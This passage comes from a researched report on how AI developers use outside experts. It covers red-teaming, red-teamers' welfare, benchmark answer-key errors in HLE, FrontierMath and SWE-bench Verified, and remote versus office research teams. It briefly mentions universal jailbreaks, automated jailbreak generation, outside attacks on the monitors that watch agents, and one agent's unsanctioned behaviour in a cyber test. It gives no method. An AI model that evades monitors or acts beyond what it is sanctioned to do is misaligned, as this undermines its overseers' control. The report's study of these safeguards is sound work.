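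The six hours are hard to compare with the thousands that Anthropic's bounty hunters spent, because the two groups attacked different safeguards in different fields. AISI's staff do have experience that few outsiders can match, because they work on several companies' systems. In 2026 they began reporting on attacks against the monitors that companies use to watch their own agents.

A government institute still depends on what the developer gives it. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 safeguards several times after the test, but AISI could not check the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied. The public therefore has independent evidence that an earlier version failed, but none on whether the updates fixed it. The testing itself also carries risks, even for an experienced institute. AISI has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour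 in one of its own cyber tests.

Employees have fewer access problems. They can attack an unfinished model, switch off one safeguard to test another, and find out why an attack worked. Ahmad and colleagues recommend employees for early exploration and for work that cannot go to outsiders because of intellectual property or legal concerns. But employees may share the assumptions of the people who built the safeguards and may be reluctant to delay a launch.

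An outsider can occasionally get similar access. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Dangerous knowledge

Outside testing is awkward for biology and weapons because the people best able to judge an answer may also learn the most from it. A successful jailbreak is also dangerous, since anyone who hears of it before the developer fixes the fault can use it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore call for strict control over access and over how findings become public.

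Anthropic reduced the risk in its bounty by choosing questions that were not hazardous to share, and it used a language model to grade the answers. These choices made it possible to run the test with hundreds of strangers, but Sharma and colleagues found that the grader had trouble separating harmless general knowledge from details that would help someone build a weapon. A bounty can show whether a safeguard blocks a subject, but a specialist still has to judge how much harm an answer could do if it got through, and a developer has good reason to keep the number of such specialists small.

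### The strain on red-teamers

Labellers may have to read disturbing text, but red-teamers also have to think of ways to produce it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that playing a malicious person causes a particular kind of strain and that employers should treat it as a workplace safety issue. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares the work to content moderation, where repeated exposure can cause lasting psychological symptoms. It also notes that little research exists on red-teamers themselves.

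In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic warned their crowd workers, let them choose their own topics and allowed them to avoid anything they found upsetting. Reviewing other people's conversations seemed riskier because the reviewers had no control over the subject. Anthropic gave that job to Upwork freelancers and paid them at least $20 an hour without a quota. The researchers let them preview and skip conversations, and talked with them every day on Slack.

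The reviewers seemed to cope well. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated themselves an average of 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several said the work was fun. But these averages come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing could have left without answering.

Interviews with other red-teamers are less reassuring. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One said the company gave some guidance in meetings but left people responsible for their own mental health. Others felt guilty about the material they made colleagues read. On one team, managers responded to men's discomfort by replacing them with women. On a government project, six junior staff attacked the model while seventeen senior engineers defended it. If that division is common, the junior staff who are most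 exposed to the material are also the least able to demand better conditions.

Many of those interviewed relied on their colleagues for support. A contractor who works alone at home may have no colleagues to turn to, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent her from describing the work to friends. Bounties add pressure to keep going, because someone who stops after a bad day gives up the chance of a prize. Developers can offer outsiders warnings, breaks, a choice of topics and access to counselling, but they have to arrange these deliberately for people they never meet.

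### What automation has changed

Automated red-teaming can spare people some of this exposure. A language model writes attacks, the developer's software runs them, and another model grades the answers. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many more requests like those written by human red-teamers. OpenAI could then repeat the test with little extra work whenever the system changed.

Anthropic used automatically generated attacks to train and test its safeguard. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a model without the safeguard and 4.4% against a model with it. The company published these results the day the public demonstration opened, and within a week a person had found a universal jailbreak.

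Since then, automation has become better at finding new attacks of this kind as well as repeating known ones. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. People often work with automated tools. Some of Anthropic's bounty hunters used language models to develop their attacks, and the experts who broke the cheaper safeguard also used automated tools. A good red-teamer may now spend more time directing such tools than writing requests by hand.

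Developers still need people to decide what the tools should look for. A program that searches for forbidden chemistry will not flag a model that has started to imitate its users' voices unless someone has specified that as a fault. People also have to judge results in fields where the automatic grader is unreliable, and a developer cannot get an independent opinion by running its own software.

Fewer people will probably qualify for this work as models improve. The crowd workers of 2022 could recognise an insult or bad advice, but Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging the risk of a model's answers will take increasing expertise, and that jailbreaks will take more effort to find.

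## Can dispersed experts build reliable evaluations?

An exam question is harder to check than a jailbreak, which anyone can confirm by repeating it, because checking the question means solving it. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the organisers may never find out. Evaluators still get many of their hardest questions from experts who never meet, and collect these into benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard method of scoring.

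### An exam written by a thousand strangers

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data vendor Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

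Each contributor submitted a question, a short answer that software could mark, a full explanation, and their name and institution. Before submission, software tested the question on several leading models. Every model had to fail if the question required an exact answer, but one could succeed if it was multiple choice, since that model might have guessed.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. Each question received one to three reviews, which contributors used to improve it. Organisers and trained reviewers then chose the final questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature* (2026), reports 6,000 candidates at this stage and 2,500 questions in the public exam. The organisers kept a separate set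 private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most accepted questions earned no money, but each made its contributor eligible to be a co-author of the paper.

### Why hard questions collect errors

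Checking questions against models removes the easy ones but keeps almost every question with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and s the share of sound questions that the models fail. If every wrong key gets through, the share of wrong keys among the surviving questions is

e / (e + (1 − e)s)

If 5% of HLE's 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key, those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that got through. The 5% is invented, many attempts may have been revisions of the same question, and a model can make the same mistake as the contributor. But the example shows how careful experts can produce a faulty exam.

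Human reviewers could have removed these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Checking each of the 2,500 public questions once by solving it would cost $425,000, almost as much as the prizes, if each took two hours and the solver earned $85 an hour, roughly the average for Mercor's experts.

The errors became a public dispute in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading.

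The organisers' own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. They attributed much of the difference to the number of reviewers. Their figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which a single expert objected. In several cases, one reviewer settled the matter with something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. Some reviewers also looked for proof when the question asked only for the most plausible option.

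The organisers estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of the answers in the whole public exam. They had students from leading American universities solve a sample of questions, let the contributors reply, removed or revised similar faulty questions elsewhere, and then audited a second sample. Each sample had 300 questions according to the preprint, but 200 according to the *Nature* article. HLE's rules required an unambiguous answer that experts in the field accept, so a lasting dispute is a fault in the question even if the answer is right.

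After the release, Scale AI announced a bounty for the first person to report each major error. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, ran a more thorough check. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review each question, its answer and the explanation, and had several models attempt the question eight times. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and Alibaba's experts chose between them.

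| Outcome of Alibaba's check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some repairs were to wording or formatting, and the uncertain questions include many that nobody on the project was qualified to settle, so three-quarters of the answers were not necessarily wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If those questions produced nearly all of the overall gain, they made up about a quarter of the exam.

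Alibaba's models compete on tests like this one, and its reviewers used models' answers as evidence. When several models make the same mistake, a reviewer may be tempted to change a correct answer key to match them. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to people, which reduces but does not eliminate this risk.

### Errors behind closed doors

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, has far fewer questions, each of them harder. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that more than 70 mathematicians helped develop the benchmark. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits its answer as a short program, so software can mark it. Epoch has published only 12 of the problems, to keep the rest out of training data.

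In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
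| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The hardest problems were no more likely than the rest to contain an error, although Epoch AI had to remove a larger share of them. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Newer models may account for part of the increase, but earlier models had also looked weaker than they were because correct answers were marked wrong.

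Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of the errors. FutureHouse found HLE's flaws within months because anyone could read the questions, whereas outsiders could not inspect most of FrontierMath. A benchmark's organisers must therefore either publish the questions, which lets models train on them, or hide them, which leaves the organisers to do all the checking. They can compromise by inviting a few outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, but this costs money, and each new reader could leak the questions.

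### When software does the marking

The original SWE-bench, published in 2023, took its programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a report of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts how the company tried to improve the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people independently checking each one. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified, and developers began routinely reporting their models' scores on it.

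OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. This time at least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for work that the description had not requested. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

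OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the full 500 have serious faults. If no model could solve those tasks honestly, the highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later version of the software had added the option the tests required. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. The repairs had been public for years, so they were probably in the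 models' training data.

Three independent reviewers missed the test faults in 2024. They may have judged whether a task looked reasonable without imagining every correct solution its tests would reject. The failures of later, more capable models gave the second group a list of tasks to examine closely. Having more reviewers also helped, but knowing which tasks to examine was probably at least as valuable.

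OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found serious problems in about 30% of the 731 public tasks. Overly strict tests were again among the causes.

### Professional work without an answer key

Much professional work has no single correct answer. HealthBench, which Gunjal and colleagues used in training, relies on physicians' rubrics instead. But *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* cites the HealthBench paper as evidence that physicians often disagree on complex health topics. With a rubric, two doctors can more easily see which criterion they dispute, but they cannot use it to determine who is right.

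GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable work, uses people both to write the tasks and to grade the results. OpenAI reports that professionals write the tasks privately, so models are less likely to have seen them, and that trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole. A reviewer can accept a good solution that the task's author never thought of, which SWE-bench's tests often could not do. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

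Human marking brings back the problem of agreement between raters, and kappa can measure it here as it does for labellers. Random mistakes by graders also have a predictable effect when they compare a model's work with a person's. If the model's work is truly better in a share p of cases, and graders recognise the better piece with probability a, the model's observed share of wins is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

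Suppose a model does better than a human on 70% of tasks and graders are right 80% of the time. The model will win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the comparisons. Grading errors pull the result towards 50%, so a model looks closer to human level than it is, whether it is better or worse. Adding more tasks makes the 62% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 70%.

### People as the yardstick

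A score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do, so evaluators hire people to attempt the same tasks and use their results as a human baseline. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Errors in the human times therefore also distort the model's result.

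Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so most of those lengths were estimates. If the estimates were all double the true times, a model that succeeded on these tasks would appear able to handle work about twice as long as it really could.

Having three people attempt each of the 31 tasks would take at least 744 hours, at eight hours per attempt, and cost about $63,000 at $85 an hour. The real cost would be higher because many tasks take longer than eight hours and some people would give up. Abandoned attempts also distort the result. If one person finishes in 6 hours, another finishes in 10, and a third gives up after 20, the average of the completed attempts is 8 hours, which makes the task look easier than it was for the group.

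When people are timed on tasks, pay matters differently than it does for writing questions. Hourly pay can make their times too long, which makes the model look better, while a bonus for speed can make the times too short. Someone who rushes and fails the task leaves no valid time.

An engineer who has worked on a program for years can repair it much faster than an equally skilled contractor seeing it for the first time. A model also starts without that experience, so comparing it with the contractor is a fairer test of its skill. But a company that wants to know whether the model could replace its engineer needs to compare it with the engineer's repair time.

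### What distance and pay explain

Few of these failures came from distance alone.

| Fault | Benchmark | Main cause | Would working in one office have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers misunderstood what some questions asked | HLE | Too little contact with the contributor | Probably |
| Reviewers did not solve the questions | HLE | Limited time and money | Only if someone paid for the time |
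| Wrong keys survived the check against models | HLE | The screening method | No |
| Tests demanded details missing from the task | SWE-bench Verified | Tests written for another purpose | Probably not |
| Models knew the solutions | SWE-bench Verified | Public source material | No |
| Many problems contained errors | FrontierMath | Epoch has not published a breakdown | Unclear |

Misunderstandings over HLE are the clearest evidence that distance causes problems, since a puzzled reviewer in the same office could have asked the contributor what he meant. But the organisers reduced them remotely, by consulting several reviewers and letting contributors reply. Gathering everyone in one office was also unrealistic, because no institution employs specialists in all of HLE's hundred or so subjects, which include classical ballet, marine biology and Biblical Hebrew.

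Pay probably did more damage. HLE offered contributors prizes and authorship for questions that the models got wrong, but a model can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong as well as because the problem is difficult. The organisers rejected many submissions, but they offered the public a reward for finding errors only after they had released the exam. Spending part of the prize money on paying people to solve the questions before release might have done more good. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this result, since difficulty was much easier to measure than correctness.

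Employees could have made most of the other mistakes. A mathematician employed by Epoch can make an error in a long calculation, and an engineer at OpenAI's headquarters can fail to notice that a test is too narrow. FrontierMath's high error rate also suggests that recruiting excellent people is not enough. Someone who did not write the problem has to solve it without seeing the answer, and the benchmark's organisers have to budget for that before publication.

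### When a developer pays for the test

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark used to test its own models and those of its competitors. According to *Thinking Machines*, the funding caused controversy over o3's score when it emerged that OpenAI had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch had held back 50 problems for independent testing. Both organisations responded that a verbal agreement forbade OpenAI to train on the problems, and they emphasised the withheld set. Epoch's page for the benchmark now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

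Outsiders cannot verify that a company has kept a verbal promise about its training data. A developer with access to the problems could also benefit without breaking the promise, by using them to choose between two versions of a model or to decide which branches of mathematics to buy training data for. *Thinking Machines* does not report that OpenAI did either.

The withheld problems allow a partial check, because a model that gained from access should do worse on them. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. If a model solves 25% of them, the margin of error (for 95% confidence) is

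1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points in either direction. An unfair advantage of five points would be lost in the noise. Testing the same model several times would reduce the luck in its answers, but not the luck in which problems Epoch had held back.

Epoch took more precautions when it tested a mathematical research system for *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Its staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could see neither the problems nor the system's work on them during the test. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, not counting the two public ones. The result was still hard to compare with others because the system had no limit on computing, whereas Epoch's standard test stops a model after a million tokens (fragments of text). A month later, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems.

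An organisation can have a stake in a test without funding it. Scale AI helped run HLE while selling training data to developers whose models HLE evaluates. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and later announced that it was no longer useful. OpenAI's audit is easier to believe because the company published evidence against its own model as well as its rivals'.

Evaluators who refuse money from AI developers still need access to the developers' models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, but it works with unreleased models and does not have to pay for all the computing it uses. METR discloses that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

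## Does research suffer when a team is spread out?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that letting people work remotely on a permanent basis had been one of the technology industry's worst mistakes. In early 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, recommended that staff working on its Gemini models come to the office at least every weekday. Both men were talking about distance between employees rather than outsourcing. Distance could do much more harm to researchers developing a new model, who constantly need each other's half-finished results, than to someone who writes exam questions at home and works mostly alone.

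### What a shared room offers

*Distance Matters* (Olson and Olson, 2000) describes teams at nine company sites that worked in shared project rooms. People would join a discussion they overheard, or help a colleague who had visibly been stuck for a while. One team covered its walls with 42 flip charts in six weeks, so anyone could refer to an idea by pointing at it.

One company found that six such teams produced twice as much software per unit of staff time as the company average and cut the time to market by two-thirds. Olson and Olson warned against attributing all of these gains to the shared room, because the teams had also learned a new development method, had no other projects, and had reached a stage that suited intense work.

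Overhearing is useful because people often don't know whom to ask. An engineer may complain about a strange result and be overheard by the colleague who caused it, two desks away. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) surveyed engineers for *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*. In an average week, the engineers dealt with 16 people at their own site but 4.9 at other sites, and they found it harder to work out whom to contact at the other sites.

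Trust suffered too. The engineers said they gave distant colleagues as much extra help as local ones, but received less from them. The two statements cannot both be true of everyone, so some people probably overestimated the help they gave or failed to notice what others did for them.

A shared room also helps people pick up tacit knowledge. A newcomer can watch an experienced colleague dismiss one warning and take another seriously, then ask why.

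Distributed teams can do some kinds of work well. Olson and Olson describe more than 1,000 engineers at four main sites who successfully maintained a large telephone system together. The structure of the software had barely changed in a decade, and everyone knew who owned which part. Even so, a newcomer needed about two years to learn what the veterans knew. When teams tried to design something new across sites, they usually ended up dividing it into parts and giving each part to one site.

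*Does Distance Still Matter?* (2014), a comparison of four studies of global software teams, argues that closely connected work can succeed at a distance because people whose tasks depend on each other make the extra effort to stay in touch. That effort may rescue a project, but it is still extra work that distance creates. In laboratory tests that Olson and Olson describe, groups of three spent 90 minutes designing an automatic post office. Those with a video link did as well as groups in one room, but spent more time clarifying things and organising themselves. Groups with only sound and a shared document did worse.

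### When a training run fails

Large training runs seem to be the best argument for keeping a team in one place, because thousands of expensive chips may sit idle while people work out how to fix a problem. Suppose the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, suddenly jumps at two in the morning after falling for weeks.

An automatic alert wakes the engineer on call. She has to decide whether to stop the run, since the loss sometimes recovers by itself. If it doesn't, she must find out whether the cause is a broken chip, a strange batch of text or a setting that makes the weights change too quickly. She then picks a checkpoint from before the fault, skips the bad text or changes the setting, and starts again. The next day, the team discusses whether the training method needs to change.

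| Step | Does speed matter? | Does being in one room help? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the jump | Yes | No, because software sends the alert |
| Decide whether to stop | Yes | Sometimes, if a colleague has seen a similar failure |
| Find the cause | Yes | Probably, if specialists must combine partial clues |
| Replace a broken chip | Yes, unless there are spares | Only the data-centre technician has to be there |
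| Restart from a checkpoint | Yes | No |
| Decide whether to change the method | Much less | Probably, because this is research |

A rough formula gives the cost of a fault:

cost = C × (n + s/2 + r)

C is the cost of an hour of computing, n is the number of hours the run continues after the fault, s is the number of hours between checkpoints, and r is the number of hours the run is stopped. The s/2 term is included because the last good checkpoint is, on average, half an interval old when the fault occurs.

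With 10,000 chips at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour each, an hour of computing (C) costs $20,000. If the engineer stops the run an hour after the fault, checkpoints are three hours apart and the repair takes two hours, the fault wastes 4.5 hours of computing on average, which costs $90,000. If she has to wait another eight hours for the one person who understands the data, the cost rises to $250,000.

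A colleague in London could prevent that wait, because it is ten in the morning there when it is two in California. Sharing an office during the day would not help at that hour. But the colleague also has to know the data, and people at separate sites have fewer chances to learn such things from each other.

Developers' records suggest that software now handles most emergencies. For *OPT* (2022), Meta trained a model on 992 chips and had to restart it by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a much larger run, on up to 16,384 chips, that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Only three required significant manual work. Neither figure shows whether the engineers who stepped in were sitting together. Still, the few faults that software cannot handle are now a stronger reason to put engineers in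 the same room than routine repairs are.

### Waiting for another site

Ordinary software work provides better evidence on how distance affects speed. Herbsleb and Mockus examined more than 7,000 software changes that two departments of Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, made between 1997 and 1999. In one department, a change took about 5 days when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when they were not. In the other, the figures were 7 and 18 days.

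When Herbsleb and Mockus adjusted for the number of people involved, the size of the change and several other factors, distance no longer had a significant effect of its own on how long a change took. Distance may still have caused delays indirectly, because changes made across sites involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. If distance makes it harder to find the right person, so that more people get involved, then adjusting for their number removes part of the effect the study was trying to measure.

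The data are correlational, and some changes may have both needed several sites and taken longer because they were unusually difficult. The survey does support the idea that distance causes some of the waiting. Engineers reported roughly two delays a month involving their own site and about as many involving other sites, but the delays involving other sites lasted 2.4 days on average, compared with 0.9 days for those at their own.

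One of the first department's sites belonged to an outside contractor in India. Its staff had limited access to Lucent's internal network but otherwise took part in projects much as Lucent's employees did. They worked on narrowly defined software that Lucent did not consider central to its business. In the other department, everyone at both sites worked for Lucent, and distance was just as strongly associated with delay, so having two employers cannot explain the result.

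In an earlier case study at Lucent, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest part of a project spread over several sites was fitting the pieces together, as Conway's law would suggest. Informal conversation between the sites had largely broken down, so people discovered late that they had made different assumptions. An AI developer could have the same problem if one office prepared the training data and another wrote the code that used it.

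### New ideas at a distance

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav ran a randomised laboratory experiment with 602 participants to test how video calls affect creativity. In Scientific American's account, pairs thought of new ideas for a product, then chose one to submit. According to Route Fifty's *Virtual Meetings Stymie Creative Teamwork* (2022), pairs who met in person produced 15% to 20% more ideas than those who met by video. But the ideas they chose were equally good in both groups.

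Brucks and Levav also ran an experiment with almost 1,500 engineers at a multinational company. Again, engineers who met in person had more ideas, and judges rated those ideas more original. Brucks told CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, that the effect would probably not fade as people got used to video calls, since it also appeared among engineers doing complicated work.

The researchers attribute this to people thinking more narrowly when they concentrate on a screen. Brucks recommends turning the camera off while looking for ideas, so that people can walk around. If she is right, much of the problem comes from the screen rather than the distance, and a remote team could easily fix that part.

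Medical Xpress (2022) reports that Brucks and Levav excluded the engineers in Poland from the field experiment because they had met in a hotel conference room and paid more attention to the coffee and cookies than to the instructions. The reason is sensible, but excluding a group after seeing how it behaved always leaves some doubt. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Virtual Collaboration Won’t Be the Death of Creativity* makes the opposite case, that quieter people are easier to hear online and that constraints can encourage inventive solutions.

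Each experiment lasted only as long as a meeting, while research takes months and depends on who hears about what. Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, studied the messages, calls and calendars of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. Some had worked remotely before the pandemic, which helped separate the effect of sending everyone home from the pandemic's other effects. According to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, people talked less with other parts of the company and spent less time in live conversation. This natural experiment is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but it measured communication, not the quality of the work. Sending a whole company home in a pandemic is also different from planning to work across several sites.

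#### Papers and patents

The largest study covers research itself. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, analysed 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents. They called a team remote if its members were in different cities. To find out whether a paper had broken new ground, they looked at how later papers cited it. If those papers also cite its sources, it probably extended existing work. If they ignore its sources, it may have replaced what came before. In the simplest case, where every later paper in the count cites the work, the score is

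D = share citing it without its sources − share citing it with them

If 60% leave out the sources and 40% include them, D is 0.2. Any score above zero counts as disruptive.

Lin and colleagues found that as the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22% and the share of disruptive patents fell from 67% to 55%. But remote and local teams also differ in size, field and experience. When the researchers adjusted for these differences and compared work by the same people, the share was 20.4% for local teams and 19.5% for remote teams for papers, and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents. The relative loss is only 3% to 4%, and it is still a correlation. Scientists may choose distant partners for projects that need many specialists and are unlikely to overturn a field.

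Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average. An important paper can have a low D, as the 2001 human genome paper does, scoring slightly below zero. A frontier training run arguably resembles the genome project more than the discovery of DNA's structure, because it applies largely known methods on an enormous scale. The study's findings therefore apply more to the search for new training methods than to the run itself.

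Its evidence on who does what may be more useful to a research manager. It comes from almost 90,000 papers in which the authors stated their contributions. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when they worked with people in their own city and in 51% when they worked remotely, but their share of the experimental work barely changed.

Junior researchers seem to lose most when a team is spread out. In local teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together was about 34%, however well known each of them was. In remote teams, it was 33% for two equally cited authors, but 23% if one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other.

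### Who learns, and who pays for it?

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, offer the closest look at how engineers learn from each other. They studied a large American online retailer where colleagues had to review important code before it went live. Some teams sat in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the pandemic closed the offices in 2020, every team was spread out, so any advantage from sitting together should have disappeared.

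Before the closure, among 1,055 engineers, those on teams in one building received 1.92 more comments on each piece of code than those on split teams. After it, the lead shrank by 1.47 comments, or about three-quarters. The effect of proximity was equal to 18.3% of the number of comments split teams had received. The comments that disappeared were disproportionately ones that a machine-learning program rated as useful.

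Being a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback between teammates as much as being several states apart. The reason seems to be that the short daily meeting was not worth a twenty-minute round trip. Most teams also had a rule that if one person had to join by video, everyone did. As a result, adding one colleague at another location reduced feedback even between teammates who still sat side by side.

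When the retailer asked people to return to the office three days a week, Emanuel and colleagues also examined code quality. Compared with engineers on scattered teams, those whose teammates were based in the same building became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, a large improvement given that such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of changes. These engineers also became 2.2 points less likely to add files that someone soon deleted. Younger and newer engineers improved about twice as much as the average.

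Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, presumably because they spent more time helping them. A company might therefore judge the office a waste of time based on one month's output, but worthwhile over a few years. Other employers would share the long-term benefit, because engineers who had trained on teams in one building were more likely to leave for better jobs while the offices were closed.

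#### Two days at home

The main evidence on the other side is a randomised trial. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) studied 1,612 graduates at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. For six months, employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in every day. Resignations were a third lower in the hybrid group, at 4.8% compared with 7.2%. The study found no difference between the groups in performance reviews or promotions over two years, in review scores for innovation, or in the amount of code that 653 engineers wrote.

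The trial is strong evidence that working from home a couple of days a week does no obvious harm, but it is weaker evidence about scattered teams. Everyone at Trip.com still spent three days a week with the same colleagues. The company also extended the policy to all staff after the experiment, so most of the two-year follow-up compared people who could all work from home.

Assigning people by birthday would also have put people from both groups on many of the same teams. If colleagues at home pushed meetings online, as they did at the American retailer, those in the office would have suffered too, and comparing the two groups would not show any loss they shared.

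The American engineers were also less experienced. They were 29 years old on average and had been at their company for 1.4 years, while Trip.com's employees were typically in their mid-thirties and had been at theirs for 6.4 years. Experienced people may lose less from a day at home, though Bloom and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on length of service.

Resignations deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments about office attendance. A researcher who leaves takes her unwritten knowledge with her, possibly to a competitor. An office rule that improves conversation but drives away two or three key people could leave a team knowing less than before.

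### What AI developers do

Frontier developers want people in offices, but not always every day and seldom in only one city. In 2025 job advertisements, OpenAI described three days a week in the office, and Anthropic asked for at least a quarter of working time, with more for some jobs. Google and Meta had introduced three-day rules for most office staff in 2022 and 2023. xAI expected many recruits to live near its San Francisco Bay Area offices or move there.

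Official rules are a poor measure of how often people meet. At the retailer, engineers came in an average of 0.6 days a week when the company encouraged two, and 1.9 days when it called for three.

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of a frontier model built by people on two continents. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind, its London laboratory, with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California. Jeff Dean in California and Oriol Vinyals in London led the technical work on the first Gemini. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), also describes training the largest version across several data centres, a separate achievement that did not depend on where the team worked.

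Gemini shows that a team on two continents can produce a frontier model, but nobody knows whether the same people would have done better in one building. Google could also afford duplicate expertise, frequent travel and excellent internal tools. Brin later urged employees to come in every day, which suggests that at least one influential person there thought distance was a problem, though he was asking people to come to their own offices, not to move to the same one.

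A much more widely spread team built BLOOM, an open model from 2022. Hundreds of researchers from many countries worked on it through BigScience, a project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face. They trained a model of 176 billion weights on 384 chips at a French public supercomputer. According to the project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), one or two chips failed in a typical week, but spare machines took over and the project saved a checkpoint every three hours. Software and storage problems stopped the run for five to ten hours at a time. The training loss jumped only once, and the model soon recovered.

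Large groups chose the data and studied the model, but a small group ran the training. Stas Bekman, an engineer who worked on it, wrote that Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the run, with help from specialists at Microsoft, Nvidia and the supercomputing centre. BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described two years earlier, so the project doesn't show that a network of volunteers could compete at the frontier.

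### How far the evidence reaches

Nobody has randomly assigned some frontier AI teams to work in one office and others to work across several. Each of the main studies differs from such an experiment in an important way.

| Study | Type of evidence | Main difference from a frontier team |
|---|---|---|
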